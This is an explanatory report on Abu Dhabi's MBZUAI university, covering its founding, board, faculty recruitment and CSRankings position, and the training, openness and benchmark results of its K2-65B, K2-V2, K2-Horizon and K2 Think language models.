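# MBZUAI: Abu Dhabi's AI university, its open K2 models and its safety research

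## How the university was founded, staffed and ranked

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a public university in Masdar City, a planned district of Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It has about 900 students and specialises in artificial intelligence and related fields such as robotics and computational biology. One of its institutes builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes much more about how it made them than most developers do. The university is named after Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's president and the ruler of Abu Dhabi.

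### Founding, control and money

Abu Dhabi announced the university in October 2019 as part of the UAE's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, a national plan to make the country a world leader in AI. The Ministry of Education licensed it in April 2020, which is why some reference works give 2020 as the founding year. The first students were due that autumn, but the pandemic delayed the start to January 2021, and teaching stayed online until the following autumn.

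The university began with 78 graduate students in machine learning and computer vision (the branch of AI that deals with images), 65 on master's courses and 13 on doctorates. MBZUAI (2020) reported 2,223 applicants and 101 offers. The first faculty had 11 professors, although Eric Xing, the university's president, puts the number at seven in *President's message*, a text for the fifth anniversary.

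MBZUAI's first undergraduates arrived in August 2025, as part of an intake of 403 students. According to MBZUAI's *Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence welcomes 400 students* (2025), more than 8,000 people applied that year and the acceptance rate was 5 per cent. Since 403 is about 5 per cent of 8,000, this rate seems to be the share of applicants who enrolled, and the share who received an offer was probably higher. A year later, MBZUAI (2026) put total enrolment above 900.

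The government of Abu Dhabi controls the university through a board of trustees. Sultan Al Jaber, the UAE's minister of industry and advanced technology, chaired the first board. In February 2025 Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed reconstituted the board with Khaldoon Al Mubarak as chairman, according to MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). Sheikh Tahnoon is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairs the emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Al Mubarak heads the agency that advises the UAE's president on strategic policy. The board also includes the chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance; Lisa Su, chief executive of the American chipmaker AMD; and Daniela Rus, who directs the computer science and AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

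Peng Xiao, chief executive of the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, holds the board seat most relevant to the university's models. He has been a trustee since the founding and also sits on Tahnoon's council. G42's general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined the board in 2025, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI board change signals new phase in university's development*. G42 is the university's partner on several models, including the reasoning system K2 Think, and these board ties mean the two are not independent of each other when they announce a model together.

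Most students pay nothing because scholarships supported by the Abu Dhabi government cover the full cost of study, an assistant vice-president of the university said in *روضة المريخي*, an interview for the newspaper Emarat Al Youm (Ibrahim, 2026). Graduate students also get a monthly stipend, health insurance and housing. The official put enrolment at about 906 students, roughly 250 of them undergraduates. Emiratis make up a fifth of all students. The official also described grants of 20,000 to 200,000 dirhams (about $5,400 to $54,000) for student projects.

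The scholarships don't cover the master's degree in applied AI. Its first students include employees of the satellite company Space42 and the state oil company Adnoc, according to The National's *MBZUAI trains Emirati engineers to use AI in satellite technology* (2026). The university has also signed external funding agreements worth 30 million dirhams, or about $8 million, according to its fact book for 2022–23.

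### Eric Xing and the hiring of professors

Xing took over in January 2021 from Michael Brady, an Oxford specialist in medical imaging who had served as interim president. Xing was already well known in machine learning, a field he had come to from biology. His first doctorate, at Rutgers, was on the molecular mechanisms of a cancer, and his second, at Berkeley, applied statistical models to genetic data. In 2004 he joined Carnegie Mellon University. There he worked on probabilistic graphical models, which represent the dependencies among uncertain quantities as a network, and on software that trains one model across many machines.

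Xing turned that second line of work into a business in 2016, when he co-founded Petuum to build AI development platforms for industry. By late 2020 the company had raised more than $120 million. In 2024 Petuum and the university, where Xing was president, co-developed K2-65B, the first of the K2 language models. The lead developer, Hector Liu, was Petuum's head of engineering. In the same year Xing co-founded GenBio AI, which develops computer models of living systems with the aim of simulating medical treatments.

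To staff a new university, Xing had to persuade established researchers to move to a place with no academic track record. On his appointment he promised them "unparalleled resources". These include scholarships that support doctoral students, whom professors in the United States usually have to fund by winning grants. The university also employed 254 researchers and postdocs by its fifth anniversary, more than two for every professor. Biologists have another reason to come. Eran Segal, who heads the life sciences division, points to the Human Phenotype Project and the Emirati Genome Program, two large collections of human health and genetic data that he calls unique to the university.

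The offer has worked, at least by headcount. The faculty grew from 11 professors at the start to 84 by the spring of 2025, and MBZUAI (2026) counted 116 in February 2026. They came from institutions including Carnegie Mellon, Stanford, Harvard, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. The university says in its publicity that "nearly half" of them joined from the world's top 100 AI institutions, but the number in its fact sheet is 45, which would be 39 per cent of 116.

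By August 2026 the faculty total had reached 140. MBZUAI (2026) listed 24 arrivals since January, of whom 13 hold residential posts. The other 11 are affiliated, adjunct or visiting professors, most of whom keep a job elsewhere. The total appears to include all 24, since adding them to the earlier 116 gives 140. The most decorated of the arrivals is Anil Jain, who remains a professor at Michigan State University. His work on fingerprint and face recognition won a major Spanish science prize in 2025.

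The resident faculty includes senior researchers such as Cedric Notredame, who came from the Centre for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona. His laboratory there created Nextflow, software that thousands of genetics laboratories now use to run their analyses. Nikos Kyrpides joined after more than two decades at the US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute. Several others are early in their careers and came from postdoctoral posts at Stanford, Purdue or the University of Texas. One of them, Numan Saeed, was the university's first doctoral graduate. The university appears to be building an ordinary department and adding famous part-time faculty to it.

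The university builds ties with established institutions through joint research as well as hiring. *MIT Schwarzman College of Computing and MBZUAI launch international collaboration* (Park, 2025) describes a five-year agreement under which MBZUAI supports joint projects with MIT, each with one lead investigator from each university. MBZUAI's long-term plan is for 400 faculty, 1,500 researchers and more than 3,000 students on a new campus.

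### How CSRankings turns professors into a rank

The university most often measures its progress by CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science institutions by the papers their professors publish. *CSRankings* takes its publication lists from DBLP, a public bibliography of computer science. Emery Berger, the computer scientist who created CSRankings, wanted a ranking that anyone could recompute, and he publishes its code and data. The best-known American ranking, by US News, is based on reputation, which it measures by surveying department heads.

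A visitor to CSRankings first chooses some areas of computer science and a span of years. Each area has a short list of conferences, because computer scientists publish their most prestigious work at conferences rather than in journals. The list for general AI consists of AAAI and IJCAI. Computer vision has CVPR, ECCV and ICCV. Machine learning has ICML, KDD and NeurIPS, and the current site adds ICLR. Natural language processing has ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. CSRankings counts only papers of at least six pages at the listed conferences.

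Under the rules in CSRankings' *FAQ*, a professor counts only if they are on the tenure track, hold at least a 75 per cent appointment for the whole academic year, and are allowed to supervise computer science doctorates alone. If volunteers apply those rules properly, the 11 affiliated, adjunct and visiting professors who arrived in 2026 add nothing to MBZUAI's score.

The site gives each paper one point and divides it equally among all the paper's authors, including students and outsiders. A professor with three co-authors gets a quarter of a point. The division is meant to stop departments from inflating their totals by adding names to papers.

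CSRankings credits these fractions to the professor's present employer. Its FAQ has no explicit rule about people who move, but this follows from how it keeps its data. Each faculty member has an affiliation entry, and anyone can propose a change to it. Once a volunteer edits the entry, all the professor's papers, including earlier ones, count toward the new university.

Finally the site combines the areas. If $c_i$ is the university's total of fractional points in area $i$, and the visitor has chosen $N$ areas, the score is

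$$\text{score} = \sqrt[N]{(c_1+1)(c_2+1)\cdots(c_N+1)}$$

This is a geometric mean, the $N$th root of the product of the totals. Adding 1 to each total keeps an area with no papers from making the whole product zero. It favours universities that are reasonably strong in every area over those that are superb in one and absent from another.

One appointment can raise a university's score considerably. Suppose a university has 15 points in machine learning and none in robotics, so its score over the two areas is √(16 × 1) = 4. It then hires a roboticist who published 12 robotics papers at her previous university, each with three co-authors. She brings 12 × ¼ = 3 points, and the score doubles to √(16 × 4) = 8 before anyone at the university has written a new paper. If the university had instead hired a machine learning professor with an identical record, the score would have risen only to √(19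 × 1), or about 4.4. Over six areas, the roboticist's three points would still raise the score by about 26 per cent.

### What the tenth place is worth

MBZUAI reported in February 2026 and again on 19 August 2026 that it ranked 10th in the world in CSRankings across six areas combined: AI, computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, robotics and computational biology. It did not say which years the ranking covered, though the rank can change with the years selected.

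The choice of areas matters even more. In June 2022, MBZUAI (2022) reported that the same website ranked it 127th across all of computer science and 30th in the four areas where it then worked. A young university with no specialists in operating systems or cryptography gets a factor of 1 for those areas, while an old one with a large department gets a much higher factor. MBZUAI chose the present six areas itself. They include robotics and computational biology, which the website places outside its AI group, and leave out web search and information retrieval, which the website places inside it. The selection is fair for a university that hires in those six fields, but "10th globally" would mislead without the list of fields.

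The university rose quickly in the ranking. MBZUAI (2022) announced 24th place in September 2022, three months after placing 30th, and credited newly hired professors such as the language researcher Preslav Nakov. MBZUAI (2023) reported 19th place the following April. In January 2024 it was 18th, and Turk noted in the newspaper Aletihad that this rested on 104 publications by 25 professors. With so few professors counted, a handful of appointments can change its rank by several places. Later rankings are not strictly comparable with these, because the university has since gone from four areas to six.

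None of this is cheating, since ambitious universities routinely recruit productive researchers and the roboticist in the example does work at her new university. But the rank is a weaker measure of research done in Abu Dhabi than a reader might suppose, because some of the papers behind it may date from a professor's years in Pittsburgh or Zurich. It also favors universities with more professors, because the formula adds up points without dividing by their number.

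Other distortions affect every university on the list. *A few thoughts on CSRankings.org* (2017), a critique on a cryptography blog, objects that professors lower their university's score when they include graduate students as authors, because credit is split among all authors and the students' shares don't count. In the example above, adding two students to each of the 12 papers would have cut the roboticist's contribution from 3 points to 2. The critique also notes that the rule favours theoretical work, which tends to have few authors, over building large systems. This second complaint applies with some force to MBZUAI, because building a language model can take a large team.

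CSRankings also leaves out papers in general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, which DBLP does not index. Alla Mikheenko, one of the 2026 arrivals, belongs to the consortium that produced the first complete sequence of a human genome, but that paper appeared in *Science*, so it does not count toward the university's rank. The site also does not count citations, teaching or released software, so a language model that thousands of people download has no effect on the rank unless its makers also publish a paper at one of the listed conferences. The tenth place is good evidence that MBZUAI employs many people who publish often at the leading AI conferences, but it does not measure the quality of the university's models.

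### The Institute of Foundation Models

Those models come from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM). A foundation model is a large model trained on very broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. MBZUAI was already using the institute's name in May 2024, when it credited Xing in *Large language model K2-65B launches globally, setting a new standard* (2024) with supporting the development of K2-65B and other large AI systems under the institute. The institute formally launched in May 2025, when its Silicon Valley laboratory opened. It now also has laboratories in Abu Dhabi and Paris.

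Besides the K2 series, MBZUAI has built Jais, a language model for Arabic and English, with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras Systems. Jais first appeared in August 2023, and the partners have since released a successor, Jais 2. Arabic has some 400 million speakers but relatively little text online, so developers have much less to train on than they do for English. The university's other large project, PAN, is a world model, which predicts how a scene will change when someone acts in it. The researchers designed PAN to continue a simulation over many steps while a user intervenes. A robot could in principle use such a model to try out an action before taking it.

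### Some terms

A language model's size usually means its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up most of the model. K2-65B has 65 billion. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, so a rare word may take several.

Developers train a model in two broad phases. In pre-training, the model processes a large body of text, 1.4 trillion tokens for K2-65B, and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. Then, in post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward it for correct ones, until it follows instructions, works through problems and uses tools such as a search engine.

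Developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in its training. Engineers need them to restart training after a hardware failure. Researchers who have the whole series can also look for the stage at which the model learned a skill such as arithmetic or developed an unwanted behavior.

Developers compare finished models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When a model has open weights (for most purposes, "weights" means the same as "parameters"), anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, which prevents outsiders from retracing how the model was made.

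## How the fully open K2 models are built and released

IFM releases its K2 models under LLM360, a standard that covers a model's whole development history. The LLM360 project began in 2023 with small models, and *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used for K2-65B. Besides the final weights, developers publish the intermediate checkpoints, the exact training data, the code for preparing data and training the model, and the logs. They also publish their fine-tuning data, the model's raw answers to benchmark questions, and a record of what went wrong during training.

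Access to the training data lets outsiders investigate why a model behaves as it does, which open weights alone do not. A researcher who notices a model repeating a false claim can search the data for the source. A company that trains the model further on legal documents can mix in some of the original text, a common way to keep a model from losing skills it already has. Without the data, it would have to guess what to mix in.

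Checkpoints are most useful together with the training data. K2-65B's data comes in chunks matched to its checkpoints, so a researcher can look up what the model was trained on between failing at a task and succeeding. Logs help other developers because they record the model's prediction error, or loss, at every step. The loss sometimes jumps suddenly, and K2-65B had two serious jumps. Each time, the team let training run for a few more steps before going back to an earlier checkpoint, and it published the damaged checkpoints for study.

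The team saved 360 checkpoints in the first stage of training but uploaded only 120 of them, because each takes up more than 100 gigabytes.

### K2-65B and K2-V2

K2-65B came out in May 2024. Liu and colleagues report that it matched Meta's Llama 2 70B on standard benchmarks with about 35 per cent less computation. A rule of thumb is enough to check the second part. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For K2-65B this gives

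$$6 \times (65 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. Llama 2 70B had 2 trillion tokens, which gives 8.4 × 10²³. The claim holds, and most of the saving comes from using 30 per cent fewer tokens. But Llama 2 was ten months old by then, and Liu and colleagues acknowledged that Meta's newer Llama 3 performed better. K2-65B was mainly of interest to people who wanted to study how a large model develops.

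IFM wanted its next model to be competitive as well. In *K2-V2*, its announcement of the December 2025 release, MBZUAI complained that developers get the strongest open-weight models, nearly all of them Chinese, without any account of what went into them. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters, and IFM trained it from scratch on about 12 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took more than nine times as much computation as K2-65B.

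The technical report, *K2-V2* (2025), describes a cautious first phase of training that relied mostly on text written by people. IFM removed duplicates from 99 snapshots of the web, then repeated the better documents, judging quality partly by how many years a page had stayed online. In a second phase, called mid-training, IFM added long documents and worked examples of reasoning. Developers often leave reasoning for post-training, but IFM expected post-training for reasoning to work better on a model that had already seen planning and backtracking. After a short round of fine-tuning, K2-V2 outperformed Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and approached the much larger Qwen3-235B.

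### The six K2-Horizon models

On 3 September 2026, IFM released six models under the name K2-Horizon. The figures below come from the technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), published that November.

| Model | Design | Parameters used per token | Pre-training tokens | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | Dense | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | Phones and other small devices |
| 3.7B | Dense | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | Assistants on personal computers |
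| 7B | Dense | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | Assistants on personal computers |
| 32B | Dense | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | An organisation's own servers |
| 36B-A4B | Mixture of experts | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | An organisation's own servers |
| 375B-A23B | Mixture of experts | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | Servers with several AI chips |

The "A" in the last two names stands for active. The flagship has 375 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion per token, which reduces the compute needed to train it. By the rule of six, counting only active parameters, its pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations, half as many as the 32B model took and less than half as many as K2-V2.

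The four models in the middle of the table share one corpus of 22 trillion tokens and one training recipe, so researchers can compare them without differences in data affecting the result. When IFM rescaled their loss curves to the same endpoint, the curves nearly coincided, although the models differ almost tenfold in size.

### Ten trillion synthetic tokens

The biggest change from K2-V2 is in the data. Other language models wrote about 10 trillion of the tokens. For mathematics, IFM had two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, solve about 250 million problems and write out their reasoning. GPT-OSS then rewrote many of the solutions as study guides and dialogues. IFM had no comparable stock of programming problems, so it used GPT-OSS to generate 259 million. Each prompt combined an algorithm, a snippet of real code and random settings such as difficulty and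 subject.

The largest set, at 3.2 trillion tokens, was generated from questions. For each question, a search system retrieved eight web documents, and GPT-OSS used them to write a specified type of text, such as a legal memorandum or a plan with its risks.

Repetition is the main risk at this scale, and IFM measured it with a compression program, since repetitive text compresses better. By this measure, an early version of the question-based set was far too repetitive. The final version, which used retrieved documents and more varied prompts, was close to natural text.

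IFM did not check the answers in most of the synthetic mathematics or run the synthetic code. *K2-Horizon* argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of tokens of sound notation and technique, so discarding it would waste more than it saved. This is plausible when the error is in the last line, but less convincing when it is at the start, because the rest of the solution may depend on it.

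IFM also had to decide how much of each kind of text to use. In trial runs with 1.5-billion-parameter models, a mix rich in instruction-and-answer data averaged 40.5 on 13 benchmarks, against 36.6 for a mix rich in web text. IFM then fitted curves to many small runs and extrapolated them to a 31-billion-parameter model, where the web-heavy mix was predicted to score higher, at 57.4 against 55.1. IFM followed this prediction, a bold choice because the extrapolation went to about 20 times the size of the largest model in the fit and 340 times the largest number of tokens.

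### Mixture of experts and Mixture-of-Value Attention

Language models of this kind consist of layers with two main parts. Attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward network in most layers with many smaller networks, the experts, and adds a router that picks a few of them for each token. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ for token $x$, $p_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives it, and $K(x)$ is the set of chosen experts, the layer computes

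$$\sum_{i \in K(x)} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

The flagship has 192 experts in each of these layers and uses eight at a time, plus one that processes every token. The design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. The flagship's weights take up 758 gigabytes.

The 36B-A4B model extends the idea to attention. There, each token has a query, a key and a value, all of them lists of numbers. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much the second token matters to the first, and its value is the information that it passes on. Normally one matrix $W_v$ turns a token's representation $x$ into its value, $xW_v$. In IFM's Mixture-of-Value Attention (MoVA), a router picks four matrices out of 64:

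$$V(x) = \sum_{i \in K(x)} p_i(x)\,\phi\big(xW_v^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is a simple curved function. Without it, the four matrices would act as a single matrix. The model stores only the combined value, so a long text takes up no more memory than it would with ordinary attention.

To test the design, IFM compared the 36B-A4B model with the dense 32B model. Both trained for the same number of steps on the same corpus, though in a different order. At the end of pre-training, the 36B-A4B model trailed by 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard benchmarks, with a seventh as many active parameters. Both then had the same amount of fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning, so the finished models are comparable too. The dense model scored higher on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work (62.6 against 58.6), and lower on τ³-Banking, a customer-service test (24.1 against 26.8). The two tied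 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

This is good evidence that the sparse design as a whole works, but weaker evidence for MoVA, because the 36B-A4B model also has ordinary experts, fewer layers and a new kind of attention gate. A cleaner test of MoVA would compare the 36B-A4B model with one that had the same experts but ordinary attention.

### How IFM trained the flagship

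IFM began pre-training the flagship before the data was ready and switched to an updated mix about halfway through. The run was unstable, and the team had to go back past the latest checkpoint to an earlier one 40 times. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. Restarting from the nearest checkpoint kept leading to another jump at almost the same step, until the engineers went back a further 3,500 steps.

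Mid-training added 1.9 trillion tokens and raised the amount of text the model can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000. It also introduced records of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a terminal.

IFM then trained five copies of the model as specialists in search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. *K2-Horizon* calls them experts too, but each is a complete model. The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts the same task many times and a checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. The software then computes

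$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

and adjusts the parameters to make attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely. If every attempt earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn from the comparison and IFM discards the task.

Merging the specialists took only a few minutes. For most parameters, the software averages the changes from only the specialists that changed them. If one specialist raises a parameter by 0.05 and the other four leave it unchanged, the merged model keeps the full 0.05, while an ordinary average would shrink it to 0.01. Attention matrices process every token, so all five specialists change them, and they need a different method. The software combines their changes in direction and preserves the original scale (it merges the singular vectors and keeps the singular values).

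The merged model kept most of what the specialists had learned and sometimes outscored them. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, it scored 68.1, against 62.5 for the search specialist. On τ³-Banking it scored 19.5, below the specialist's 24.0 but well above the 11.0 recorded before specialist training.

The last stage was fine-tuning on 330 billion tokens, largely demonstrations by two open-weight Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Moonshot's Kimi K3 (no relation to the K2 series). Fine-tuning raised the Terminal-Bench score more than reinforcement learning did. The score rose from 37.8 to 46.1 with the merged specialists, then to 70.2 with fine-tuning. Part of the second gain came from familiarity with the test's setup, because the demonstrations included sessions in the same software that runs Terminal-Bench. The model learned from these sessions to wait for a slow terminal instead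 of repeatedly interrupting it.

### Results against other models

*K2-Horizon* compares the flagship with four open-weight rivals: GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3, Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The flagship came first or second on most tests of coding and agentic work. Its best results were 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a tool-use test on which GLM-5.2 scored 59.9, and 48.4 on a test of questions about large codebases.

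However, the choice of rivals makes the flagship look stronger. The same report compares Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B only with the 32B model, although Qwen beats the flagship on six of the nine measures available for both. The table shows Qwen's scores alongside those of the other models on seven of those nine measures.

| Test | K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax M3 | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.8 27B |
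|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 375B | 753B | 428B | 975B | 550B | 27B |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 34.0 | 34.6 | 15.3 | 29.1 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 70.2 | 77.9 | 65.2 | 55.1 | 53.9 | 79.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.7 | 50.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 39.9 | 44.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 32.0 | 41.1 | 39.0 | 31.9 | 28.4 | 33.9 |
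| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 87.3 | 89.5 | 92.9 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 90.5 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 8.6 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 76.0 | 76.7 | 80.3 | 73.3 | 71.0 | 77.3 |

IFM singles out expert-level science as the flagship's weakness. GLM-5.2 leads it by nine points on Humanity's Last Exam and scores more than twice as high on CritPt. The flagship also answers fewer factual questions correctly than some rivals, with 23.0 per cent accuracy on the AA-Omniscience quiz against 41.6 for Inkling. But it is much more likely than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to decline to answer rather than give a wrong answer, with a non-hallucination score of 74.7 on the same quiz against Luna's 7.4.

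IFM trained for this directly. On answerable questions, the instruction-following specialist received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for declining to answer, so guessing raised its expected reward only when it had more than a one-in-four chance of being right. This reward can't fully explain the improvement, because the merged model still scored only 34.9 and most of the gain came with the later fine-tuning.

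The evidence for K2-Horizon is stronger at small sizes. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on fixing real software bugs, its 7B model scored 72.4 and its 3.7B model scored 65.6, both ahead of Alibaba's larger Qwen3.5 9B, which scored 50.8.

At launch, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the flagship 47 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That was 30 more than its predecessor, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points and Ships Its Weights Free* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) had noted higher scores for other models, with 52 for Qwen3.8 27B and 53 for both GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

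Artificial Analysis has since moved to a new version of the index, so later scores are not comparable with the 47. Its *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* lists the flagship at 31 points on the new version, compared with a median of 18 for open-weight models above 150 billion parameters. The flagship is still well ahead of the typical large open model, but the median doesn't show how far it is from the best ones.

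### Whether the release is complete

On launch day, MBZUAI (2026) called K2-Horizon the largest fully open release in history and said that every model came with its weights, code, training data and methodology. Hector Liu, who directs IFM's Silicon Valley lab, said developers could "verify every claim we make along the way".

They could not yet do so. A day later, IFM was still promising on *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, the download page for a compressed version of the flagship, that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released". It made the same promise in *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B*. The 32B model was unfinished, and IFM offered a preliminary version in *K2 Horizon 32B GGUF*, with the final one to follow. IFM had already released the intermediate checkpoints for only some of the models, such as the one in *K2 Horizon 7B GGUF*.

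By November IFM had done much of what it promised. *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints across the six models, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs from 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The data consists of the processed web text and the synthetic collections that IFM made for pre-training.

Some of the corpus is still missing from the download. IFM does not redistribute the public datasets it used for web text, code and mathematics, most of which outsiders can get from their original publishers. It also withholds its multilingual collection, which makes up about 7 per cent of the pre-training mix and includes the Arabic corpus assembled for Jais. That corpus would be harder to rebuild from public sources.

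The more serious gap is in the later stages. IFM offers the pipelines that produced the mid-training and post-training data, but not the roughly 1.17 trillion tokens of data itself. Anyone who runs the pipelines will have to pay for the computing and will get different text, because language models choose words partly at random. Outsiders can therefore study and imitate these stages, but they can't repeat them exactly or search everything the model was trained on. K2-Horizon is less open in this respect than K2-V2, for which IFM published both the mid-training and fine-tuning datasets.

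Artificial Analysis's Openness Index awards up to 18 points for access to a model's weights, data and methods and for their licences, then converts the total to a scale of 100. K2-V2 scores 89, the same as Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and the Swiss model Apertus, and loses points only because its data licences require attribution. K2-Horizon is not in the index's top 15. It would probably score lower than K2-V2, because full marks for data access require a developer to share all the data.

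MBZUAI's claim to the largest fully open release depends on how strictly one reads "fully". The biggest models that score 89 on the index have 70 billion parameters, and the K2-Horizon flagship has more than five times as many. The flagship does not meet the standard that Liu and colleagues applied to K2-65B, which includes releasing the exact data, but it is still far more open than a release of weights alone. IFM could supply most of what is missing by publishing the mid- and post-training data it already has.

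## K2 Think: how the reasoning system works and why its results were disputed

IFM released K2 Think on 9 September 2025, between K2-65B and K2-V2. It is a reasoning system that works through a problem at length before answering. IFM built it on Qwen2.5-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Researchers at ETH Zurich soon disputed its benchmark results. They could do so in detail because IFM had trained it on public datasets, which anyone can search for test questions.

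### One question through the system

IFM gives a sample question on the model's download page: what is the next prime number after 2600? In the full system, which Cheng, Fan and colleagues describe in *K2-Think*, this question first goes to an outside language model, the planner, which picks out the key concepts and writes a short plan. Here the plan might be to take each odd number after 2600 in turn and divide it by every prime up to its square root. IFM does not allow the planner to give the answer or any of the reasoning.

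The 32-billion-parameter model receives the question and the plan and writes three separate answers, which differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. One might stop at 2603, which looks prime but equals 19 × 137, while another goes on to the correct answer, 2609. An outside model then compares the answers two at a time, discarding the worse one each time, and the user sees the one that remains.

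Researchers call this best-of-n sampling. If a model has a probability $p$ of solving a problem and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts is right is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the model solves a problem half the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts is right is 87.5 per cent. The system reaches that rate only if the judge always picks a right answer when there is one, and picking at random would leave it at 50 per cent. Some of K2 Think's ability therefore comes from the judge, which Cheng and colleagues describe only as an independent language model.

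Generating three long answers takes time. An Nvidia H100 chip needs just under three minutes to generate 32,000 tokens, a typical length for a hard problem, while hardware from Cerebras needs 16 seconds. Ordinary AI chips fetch the model's weights from separate memory for every token, but Cerebras's chip is large enough to hold all the weights. The service also uses speculative decoding, in which a process that needs less computing power guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks the guesses together.

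### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

IFM chose Qwen2.5-32B partly because Alibaba had not tuned it for reasoning, which made it a good test of IFM's own methods. IFM first fine-tuned the model on AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, a public collection of problems with long worked solutions. Learning to predict these solutions token by token taught the model to write out its reasoning before giving an answer. Most of the improvement came before the model had gone through the whole collection once. The fine-tuned model solved about 79 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024 and 72 per cent in AIME 2025, two editions of an American mathematics contest.

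IFM then trained the model using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses problems whose answers a program can check, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. IFM used its own Guru dataset, which has nearly 92,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic, simulation and table reading.

The learning rule scores each attempt against the others at the same problem, using the formula given above for K2-Horizon. Suppose the model tries the prime-number question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct attempt scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one scores about −0.6, so training favours the correct one. This method doesn't need written solutions for the model to copy, but an attempt that reaches the right answer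 by bad reasoning also earns the full reward.

Reinforcement learning added much less than fine-tuning had. Cheng and colleagues report that it improved the AIME 2024 score by only about 5 per cent. The same training applied directly to Qwen2.5-32B improved that model's score by nearly 40 per cent, but it started so low that its final score was still worse. The researchers suspect that heavy fine-tuning makes a model less able to explore other ways of solving a problem. They also tried a common way to save computation, limiting answers to 16,000 tokens at first and then allowing 32,000, but the model never regained the score it had before reinforcement learning.

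### The launch claim

MBZUAI (2025) announced that K2 Think "outperforms flagship reasoning models that are 20X larger" and led all open-source models in mathematics. The size comparison was evidently with DeepSeek V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, 21 times as many as K2 Think. But DeepSeek V3.1 is a mixture of experts that uses only about 37 billion parameters per token, so K2 Think needs far less memory than DeepSeek V3.1 but not much less computation per token.

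The table shows the scores Cheng and colleagues reported on four mathematics tests, as percentages of problems solved. HMMT is a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students, and Omni-MATH-HARD consists of olympiad problems. The second-to-last column combines the tests by counting every question equally, as IFM did, and the last column counts every test equally.

| System | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | Omni-MATH-HARD | Questions equal | Tests equal |
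|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Think, model alone | 86.26 | 77.72 | 66.46 | 56.74 | 63.6 | 71.8 |
| With plan | 85.21 | 81.04 | 71.87 | 58.97 | 66.0 | 74.3 |
| With best of three | 90.77 | 81.22 | 71.16 | 59.47 | 66.9 | 75.7 |
| Full system | 90.83 | 81.24 | 73.75 | 60.73 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| Nemotron 32B | 87.09 | 82.71 | 67.29 | 58.88 | 65.8 | 74.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 89.58 | 84.59 | 81.88 | 57.76 | 67.2 | 78.5 |
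| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91.87 | 82.49 | 83.54 | 53.22 | 64.4 | 77.8 |

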